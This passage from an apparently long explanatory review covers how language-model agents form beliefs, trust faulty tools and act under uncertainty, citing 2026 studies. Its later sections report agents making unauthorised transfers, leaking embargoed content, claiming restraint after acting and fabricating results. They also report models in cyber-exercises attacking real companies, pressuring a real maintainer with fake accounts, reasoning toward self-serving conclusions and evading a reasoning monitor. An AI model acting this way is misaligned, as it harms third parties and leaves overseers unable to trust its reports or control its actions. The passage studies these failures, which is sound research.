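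up to a maximum of 0.99. Evidence for a rival conclusion cuts the number to 0.25.

In ALFWorld, an agent with BeliefMem completed 58.7% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory system and 22.4% with no memory. The BeliefMem agent completed 59.9% when it had only half of the stored experience. On questions about long conversations, BeliefMem beat the best rival by only 1 to 3 points. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the ALFWorld memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions.

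Liao and colleagues state that the numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, and the scoring rules show why. A new conclusion always enters the memory with a score between 0.7 and 0.9, so even a guess that the model rates at 0.3 starts at 0.7. The update also treats every piece of evidence as independent. Three entries of strength 0.7 raise a conclusion to 0.97, even if all three are copies of the same log line. One contrary observation, however weak, cuts a score of 0.99 to 0.25, so a single wrong tool result could overturn a well-supported conclusion. The scores may be good enough to remind an agent of its alternatives, but the agent should not use them in an expected-utility calculation.

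### A belief outside the model

In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program does all the arithmetic instead of the language model. The program holds a probability for each possible state and updates it in the standard two steps, prediction and then correction. The language model receives only the resulting probabilities, a fixed description of the task and a list of actions, not the record of past actions and observations.

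Some agents hide the record of past steps from the language model and show it only the current probabilities, because two histories can justify the same belief and still lead the model to act differently. For example, an agent that reads a log and then a file list should end up with the same belief as one that reads them in the opposite order, if nothing has changed in between. But the two histories produce different texts, and the wording or order can affect the model's choice. If the model sees only the probabilities, its choice cannot depend on how the agent reached them.

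Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that a model working this way follows a valid policy for the underlying POMDP, and that some policy of this kind is optimal, though the language model may not find it. In their standard prompt, they tell the model to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward. With the software agent's figures, the expected immediate rewards are −20.3 for deleting the folder, −1 for opening the backup and 0 for leaving the folder alone, so the agent would do nothing. The benefit of opening the backup comes one step later, and the belief alone does not make the model look ahead.

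The engine also needs a complete list of states and the probability of every observation in each state. A textbook puzzle provides these, but for the server someone would have to specify how often a log records success when the backup is unreadable. If the engine receives an observation that is impossible under its model, it alerts an operator. Less obvious errors in the model would produce precise but wrong beliefs without any warning.

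The experiments provide less support than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes six comparison methods, ten ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) and a replication on an open-weight model. To save money, Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only three of the comparison methods and three of the ablations, and skipped the replication.

### Labelling each claim

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to maintain the belief in words. One copy of the model rewrites the belief after each observation, and another chooses the action from the goal, the belief and the latest observation. The belief is a list of short claims, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. For the software agent, the list might include "there is a log entry" (confirmed), "this folder has a backup"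 (probable) and "someone can restore it" (unknown). Because the list replaces the history, the amount of text the model reads stays nearly constant however long the run lasts.

Reinforcement learning trains the two copies together. The copy that acts receives a reward for completing the task. The copy that writes the belief receives rewards for including new facts, dropping outdated ones, matching the true state, using the whole range of labels and contributing to a success. A larger language model judges the first three criteria.

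Singh and colleagues trained two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on text games in which the player explores rooms and finds objects. They then tested the models on harder versions of these games and on two other kinds of game. The table shows success rates averaged over the three kinds.

| Version | 3-billion model | 4-billion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 72.8% | 79.3% |
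| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, belief writer not trained further | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary, summariser not trained | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Trained to act on the full history, no written belief | 58.3% | 74.0% |

The plain summary did far worse than the full method, but much of that difference comes from training. The summary scored about 12 points lower than an untrained writer that still used the labels. The larger model did worse with a two-label belief than with no written belief. The gains were also uneven. In the cooking games, the larger model did better when it acted on the full history (75.5%) than with Agent-BRACE (69.0%), and in ALFWorld the method raised success only from 27.9% to 30.7%.

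The strongest labels were fairly reliable. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones were true, and the share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% over a game. To assess all the labels together, Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score improved from 0.40 at the start to 0.28 by step 14. This is still worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, although the team describes it as below 0.25.

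Converting the labels to probabilities may explain much of that poor score. The conversion gives "unknown" a probability of 0, although the model's instructions define the label as no evidence either way. Between 54% and 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true, and each counted as the largest possible error. The reward for using the whole range of labels may also have encouraged the model to hedge on facts it had good reason to believe. The calibration figures also depend on the judge, because the same language model scored the beliefs in training and decided which claims were true.

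Singh and colleagues argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, because a hesitant agent keeps looking for evidence. That holds for most of the labels, but an agent about to delete a folder would rely on the highest one, "confirmed". A 95% chance that a "confirmed" backup exists is well below the 99.9% at which the software agent could skip the check.

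## How far agents trust faulty tool results

Most of the software agent's confidence in the backup comes from a single log entry, which could be wrong. Like the robot's distance sensor, a tool has an error rate, which determines how much a result should change the agent's belief.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

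new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

Suppose that before reading the log, the agent believes there is an 80% chance that a good backup exists, or odds of 4 to 1. The log shows a completed backup in 97% of cases where a good one exists and in 12% of cases where none does. Seeing that entry therefore multiplies the odds by about 8, to 32 to 1, which corresponds to the probability of 0.97 used so far. The agent would need a probability of 0.999 to skip the check, which would require a log that wrongly shows a completed backup in only about 1 in 260 cases where no good one exists.

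*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no report with probability q of being correct can multiply the odds of what it reports by at most q/(1 − q). If a source is right 80% of the time, its report can multiply those odds by no more than 4, however confident the wording.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared small language models with this standard in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They added a hint to four-choice questions and told the models how often its source was right. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 3r/(1 − r). At r = 25% the source does no better than random guessing, so the hint carries no information and the multiplier is 1.

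Raising the source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the multiplier 361-fold. On average, it increased about 4-fold in Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5-fold in Gemma 4-E2B. Both models moved towards the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was zero.

Larger models discount unreliable sources more, but the amount varies between models. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models received an estimate of a rate from a source described as reliable or unreliable, then saw evidence against it. After sixteen observations, Qwen3-32B still gave the estimate a weight of 0.45 when the source was unreliable and 0.83 when it was reliable. Gemma-3-27B gave it 0.74 when the source was unreliable and 0.88 when it was reliable.

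### False search results, summaries and sums

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and altered what the tools returned:

- Web search: agents answered 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, this could be a former chancellor, the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name.
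- Sub-agent: a second language model supplied summaries of papers and novels. The researchers replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one, or added a false claim.
- Code executor: agents ran code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied every number in the output by a wrong factor and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often an agent that received the false content included it in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages for plausible errors, which in arithmetic are results wrong by a factor of at most two.

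| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The agents took plausibility into account. They adopted 37% of the invented search answers and 13% of the unrelated ones. In arithmetic, they adopted 56% of the plausible errors that kept the right sign and 15% of those that reversed it. But they also gave up facts they knew well. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

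Resistance to one tool's false results did not carry over to another's. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted only 5% of the plausible false calculations but 68% of the plausible false search answers.

The team also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted between 49% and 59% of the plausible false answers, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. The override rates are imprecise because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval is 14% to 55%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

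Errors also compound across tools. On 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results.

### Doubts missing from the answer

In many of these runs, the agent's reasoning included doubts about the result. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and the correct value in 73% and 64%, but their final answers included a warning to the user in 0% and 7%. Across all 14 models, agents included a warning with 4.2% of the false search answers and calculations they passed on, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer.

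The Qwen figures probably overstate how often the models recognised the fault, because remarks about rounding or formatting also counted as conflicts. The GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning.

The agents may have accepted the false arithmetic results partly because the prompt told them to use the code executor. When Yang and colleagues put the same false numbers in the user's message or under a "context" heading, with no tool involved, the average adoption rate fell from 40% to 2% and 4%, respectively. False search answers were at least as persuasive in those positions as in a tool result. A test that pastes false evidence into a prompt may therefore greatly underestimate how readily an agent accepts it from a tool.

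### Prompts, labels and training

The team tried three added instructions on six of the models. The first figure in each cell is accuracy when the tool was right, and the second is the share of plausible errors the model adopted.

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% / 75.4% | 68.1% / 39.0% | 99.8% / 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% / 67.6% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 100.0% / 31.2% |
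| Verify conflicting results with more calls | 94.2% / 70.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% / 72.0% | 66.4% / 38.0% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Asking the agent to verify gave the best balance, because it reduced adoption of faulty results without lowering accuracy. The experiment may understate the value of verification, because repeated searches returned the same false answer and repeated calculations returned the same wrong factor. Calling the same tool again therefore could not expose the error, but an independent source might.

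Reliability labels had less effect. When told to consider the labels, the six models adopted 70.3% of false search answers labelled "Low" and 74.9% of those labelled "High". With numerical scores of 0.10 and 0.95, the rates were 71.5% and 73.7%. If the scores represent the chance that a result is correct, the difference should be far larger under Bayes' rule, as it should have been for the hints that Guo and colleagues tested.

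Further training did little to stop models from adopting false search answers. The most consistent method, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered the adoption rate by 1 to 5 points. Each of the other main methods raised it in at least one of the three models tested.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling a model that interprets images to distrust tools that contradict the image. Without this instruction, when an object detector wrongly reported that a visible object was absent, the model gave an average probability of 0.14 that it could see the object, compared with 0.99 when the report was correct. The instruction raised the first figure to 0.46 and barely changed the second.

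### When a tool is worse than none

An agent with a corrupted tool can be less accurate than one with a working tool but still more accurate than one with no tool. To find out when a corrupted tool is worse than none, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept the agent and its prompt fixed and varied only the tool results, which were correct, absent or misleading. In the main misleading condition, every search returned paragraphs from the wrong pages.

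| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

The scores for multi-step questions measure how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct one, and the other scores are percentages correct. The break-even column, calculated from the three scores, gives the share of runs in which the tool must be right for the agent to do better with it than without it. This assumes that each run's results are either all correct or all misleading. The break-even share is higher for GPT-4o than for Qwen2.5-7B because GPT-4o answers more questions correctly from memory, so misleading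 results can spoil more of its answers.

Persistent search errors caused most of the drop in performance. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below its score with correct results.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that accepts a result only if repeated queries agree. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all the misleading results, but the score improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own weak knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made performance worse. The software agent has a better fallback, because if it rejects the log entry, it can leave the folder alone and lose almost nothing.

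Doubtful language was no sign of caution either. Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging words at the first step of runs that later failed.

### Incomplete data and visible errors

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into 30 multi-step tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They tested four agents on nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

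| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended in fabrication, compared with 15% when the operating system denied access to a file. To isolate the cause, another test replaced the result of the same call with either incomplete data or an explicit refusal. The fabrication rate was 35% with incomplete data and 16% with a refusal.

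"Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of these answers. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, wrongly assumed that the data was complete, and added the rows up correctly. It reported a total of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The software agent could make the same mistake if a program comparing the folder with its backup stopped after the first thousand files and reported no differences.

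Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Once an error appears, a stronger language model reviews each step and can send the agent corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks that the answer's main figures appear in some tool result and recalculates sums, averages and counts. A language model also checks that the answer addresses the original question. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once.

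The monitor raised the share of correct runs from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. Incomplete data often produces no error to alert the monitor, and a total calculated from half the rows passes a check against those same rows. A prompt telling the agent never to invent values cut fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not help with incomplete data. Removing the agent's step-by-step reasoning raised the overall fabrication rate to 25.6%.

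### Do larger models trust tools less?

Within each model family that Yang and colleagues tested, the larger model adopted fewer plausible but false search answers. For example, Gemma-4-31B adopted 66% of them, while the 12-billion-parameter version adopted 79%. The pattern did not hold for every tool, as GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more false calculations than GPT-OSS-20B.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the opposite trend. Their agents had to identify the subject of a research paper and could consult a graph neural network that learns from the citations between papers. Agents using Qwen2.5 models gave the same answer as the network 60% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion.

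Greater agreement with the network was partly a sign of competence. The network was right 30% to 71% of the time, depending on how often a paper's neighbours in the citation graph shared its subject, while the 7-billion-parameter model alone was right 16% to 42% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model disagreed with the network more often and was 12 to 28 points less accurate. Two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, also deferred less and did worse than the network.

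Wang and Vemuri measure how much the agent loses by deferring to the network. They compare it with an oracle that always picks the best of three answers: the agent's answer with the network, its answer with a tool that looks up neighbouring papers' subjects, and its answer with neither. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, the agent trailed the oracle by 12 points with the 3-billion-parameter model and 22 with the 7-billion one. But the agent that consulted the network did not have the lookup tool, so part of the gap comes from the missing tool. The oracle also chooses with hindsight, and the best selection rules without it gained only about 3 to 6 points on average, out of a possible 17.5.

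The two findings are compatible because a larger model has learned more facts that can contradict a false search result, but it also uses tools more reliably and may follow a tool that has better information. Neither effect guarantees that the model will detect what a tool failed to check. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of the models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, detected that a set of records was physically impossible. Gemini 3 Flash relied on a verification tool that did not test for this. Similarly, a program that confirms a backup is readable may not check that it contains the right folder.

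### When following the tool is reasonable

One defense of these agents is that tools are usually right. Suppose a model gets 85% of calculations right and a code executor gets 99% right, with independent errors. When they disagree, the executor is about 17 times as likely as the model to be right. An agent that reasons this way would adopt nearly every false result that did not look odd. Its override rate would be close to 100% in an experiment that counts only false results, even though its policy works well in ordinary use.

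The objection is strongest when the agent has little knowledge of its own. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, a sub-agent read a long text and reported on it to an agent that had not read it. The override rate was 92%, but the models had answered only 40% of the test's four-choice questions correctly without the text. Many of their correct answers were therefore probably guesses, and the report was better evidence.

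The objection is weaker when the result itself gives reason for doubt. A positive number raised to a power cannot be negative, so an agent should reject such a result however reliable the executor usually is. A tool's good record also doesn't justify hiding a conflict from the user.

A fairer test scores agents on both correct and false results. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) first recorded each model's answer without a tool, then supplied a tool result known to be right or wrong. When their own answer was wrong and the tool's was right, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the tool in 86% to 93% of cases. When their own answer was right and the tool's was false, they kept their own in only 7% to 17% of cases. A 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better on both measures, at 96% and 21%, but was worse at declining to answer after an explicit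 tool error.

Using both measures also shows when a remedy merely makes the agent distrust tools in general. One form of fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that Mistral-7B kept from 11% to 53%, but reduced how often it followed correct tools from 86% to 58%. The same training helped Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B keep more correct answers without following correct tools less often. Warning Llama-3.1-8B that the tool might be unreliable raised the share of correct answers it kept by 13 percentage points, but the model then followed correct tools 7 points less often and was much less likely to decline to answer after a tool error.

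Liu and colleagues asked their image-reading agent for its best answer before and after each tool call. About 12% of calls changed a wrong answer to a right one and 10% did the reverse, so the agent gained little overall from its tools.

These measures give every wrong answer the same weight, whether it misinforms a user or leads to a deletion.

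## Whether agents act on what they believe

An accurate belief prevents harm only if the agent acts on it. The software agent could correctly put the chance of a good backup at 0.97, have an easy way to check, and still delete the folder unchecked. The Qwen models failed in much the same way when they questioned false calculations in their reasoning and then reported them without a warning. Someone who sees only an agent's actions can't tell this failure from a wrong belief, so researchers have tried to measure the two separately.

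### Splitting regret into two parts

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, start from regret, which is the value of the best action in a given state minus the value of the action the agent took. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s, and let E be the average over the agent's belief about the state. The expected regret is exactly the sum of two parts:

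belief–action gap = max over a′ of E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

value of knowing the state = E[max over a′ of Q(s, a′)] − max over a′ of E[Q(s, a′)].

The gap is what the agent loses by not taking the best action under its own belief. The rest of the agent's loss is the value of information about the state.

Suppose the software agent deletes the folder when p = 0.97, for an expected utility of −20.3. An agent that always knew whether a backup existed would average 9.7, so the expected regret is 30.0. Checking first would average 8.7, so the belief–action gap is 29.0. The remaining 1.0 of regret comes from not knowing whether a backup existed.

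The gap cannot reveal a false belief, because it measures the action only against what the agent believes. If the agent misread the log and put the chance of a backup at 0.9999, deleting would be the best action given that belief, so the gap would be zero even if no backup existed.

### Measuring the gap in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on a text map of a 9-by-9 grid. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. Each prompt showed the whole map and whether the model held the key, but not its earlier moves. The map has only 142 possible states, so the researchers knew the best move in each. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

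They estimated beliefs with probes, small classifiers trained to decode facts from a model's activations. The probes predicted the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. For values, the team used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's preferences from its choices. It gave each state a value V, chosen so that the model's moves fitted the rule

P(move) ∝ exp(V(next state)).

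The team made these estimates once with the model forced to move immediately and once after it had reasoned.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the estimated belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After the model reasoned, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, even though the estimated beliefs were less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the estimate of the state more certain.

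Both estimates are weak, though. The map showed the agent's position, so the model had little reason to be uncertain about it. In states absent from their training data, the probes found the exact cell 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. The later probes used activations from the last three tokens before the move, which may hold more information about the chosen move than about the position. The higher entropy may therefore mean only that the belief had become harder to decode.

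The inferred values predicted 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The researchers fitted these values to the model's own moves, separately for each condition, so a better fit may account for part of the smaller gap. In states new to the probes, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but total regret hardly changed.

In other tests, which don't rely on the inferred values, the team asked the model questions about the map separately from its moves. In three cases, it correctly answered that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still chose that direction. The model's preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but at least one of its six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

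The text of the reasoning had much more influence. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it 62.5% of the time, even when it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. A model may therefore act on a bad argument it has written, despite having the facts to reject that argument.

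### Holding back when something is wrong

*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents with more realistic tools hold back when they should. It has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and should refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs in a single detail of the instruction, the tools or the environment. In one pair, the agent must write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document, but in the altered task the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

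| Agent | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Opus 4.7 was the only model better at holding back than at acting. Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would have modified data or sent something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information.

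The 59.1% somewhat understates their restraint. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took no critical action but never said it was declining, which the benchmark counts as a failure. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back.

In some tasks, the problem appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool result had shown the problem before the agent went ahead. The agent may not have taken in every such result, but some agents mentioned the problem themselves. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorised $500 transfers. In other cases, agents looked too late, as when seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions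 for rebooking it contradicted each other.

### Tests that reached real systems

The sandbox contained all of those mistakes, but in 2026 models under test also affected real systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four such incidents in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026). All four happened in exercises that asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

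- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and altered its user records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems after its assigned target went offline. It stopped attacking one when it recognised a real company.
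- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had tried to end the task and a faulty command prevented it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident in July 2026. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

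The models might have misunderstood their situation, understood it but not acted on that understanding, or put finishing the task above avoiding harm. Investigators tried to distinguish between these explanations by replaying parts of the runs with altered information and simulated tools.

### False beliefs

A false belief that it had permission best explains Opus 4.7's actions. When Anthropic's researchers interrupted the run with questions, the model said 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had permission to access it. Adding a record of the company's long history made no difference in replays, because the model already accepted that it was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's system from 69% to 23%, and in most of the replays where it still did so, it only read data. A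 direct prohibition from the operator stopped the access completely.

The model falsely believed it had permission, and it held that belief carelessly. In replays without a notice, it questioned its permission only 1.5% of the time. When asked who had granted the permission, it always conceded that it had none.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements at face value and attributed the attacks to this belief. It has since withdrawn that explanation as too strong a claim about what the model believed. The researchers showed each tool result from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the original clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair because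 the researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the original could ignore the question. But in its reasoning, the original described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so it did more than overlook the evidence.

### Beliefs that did not govern the action

Mythos 5 also carried on when it accepted that its target might be real. Anthropic's researchers added signs that the target was real just as the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which its reasoning allowed for that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often.

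Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran a stronger version of this test on the AISI incident. In long runs, software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the attack would have real consequences. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns.

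When the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its attack rate stayed the same however many clarifications the summary contained. With all 16, it continued in all 25 replays, which means it either prepared an attack or carried one out. The table compares the effects of facts and instructions in the two investigations.

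| Replay | What the researchers added | Replays in which the model continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | A plain statement that it was real | 0% by the original route |
| Mythos 5, AISI incident | 16 clarifications | 100% |
| | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 12% |

The plain statement worked in one investigation and failed in the other, perhaps because of where the researchers put it. Anthropic's team placed it in the latest tool result, whereas in the other investigation the clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. Another Anthropic test supports this explanation. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three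 of the model's own turns followed it.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models. Six of them, including two from OpenAI, often continued an attack that they said would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued, though it may have suspected a test. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Claude, showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

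A model's answer to a separate question also doesn't prove that it held the same belief while it worked, because the question directs its attention to harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays where it attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The model had the knowledge, as gpt-oss-20b did when it walked into walls, but may not have used it until someone asked.

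### Priorities that shape beliefs

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of this a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which is common among human programmers. If Mythos 5 had simply been bad at reading evidence, it should have made mistakes in both directions. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on, although the new evidence mostly pointed the other way.

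Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Other results fit that interpretation. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing. It retracted the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In a separate set of 100 simulated challenges, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Opus 5.5 never tried, and mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

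The priorities were not absolute, since a plain statement or prohibition usually worked. When the internal research model's instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it took that option in every replay within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that its behavior came from pressure to finish rather than indifference to harm.

Nobody has traced that pressure to its source. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them complete tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found milder forms of such reasoning during training. These did not become more common as training went on, and more alignment training reduced them.

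Newer models behave better, but how much better is uncertain. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so some of their restraint may depend on that suspicion.

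Expected-utility calculations assume that an agent's probabilities do not depend on what it wants, and motivated reasoning violates that assumption. A software agent under pressure to free space might put the chance that a backup exists at 0.9999 because a figure that high would justify deleting files. Testing its calibration with separate questions could miss this bias, which appears only during the task. The agent's reasoning can also mislead anyone who relies on it for supervision. A monitor at Anthropic that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions in the package incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of them.

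## When to check, ask or stop before acting

An agent that interprets its evidence without bias and acts on its beliefs still has to decide whether it knows enough to proceed. The software agent can delete the folder, find out more, ask the user or give up. Its best choice depends on how uncertain it is and what causes the uncertainty.

### Matching the response to the doubt

Suppose the user writes "delete the old project folder", and the server has two old project folders. The agent has to ask which one the user meant, but it should check for itself whether last night's backup finished. Lin and colleagues point out that asking people for facts they may not know takes up their time without reducing the agent's uncertainty.

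| Source of doubt | Response | For the software agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request has several readings | Ask the user | Ask which of the two folders to delete |
| A fact is missing | Look it up | Find out when the last backup ran |
| A tool may be wrong | Test its result against another source | Open the backup instead of rereading the log |
| No check can settle an irreversible step | Stop and report | Leave the folder alone while the backup server is offline |

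If the chance of a good backup is 0.97, deleting the folder unchecked has an expected utility of −20.3, so the software agent does better by stopping, which has a utility of 0. The agent may also be able to make the step reversible, for example by moving the folder to cheaper storage for a month. If this frees the same space and limits the loss from a mistake to 20, the expected utility is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 9.1, which is higher than the 8.7 from a perfect check.

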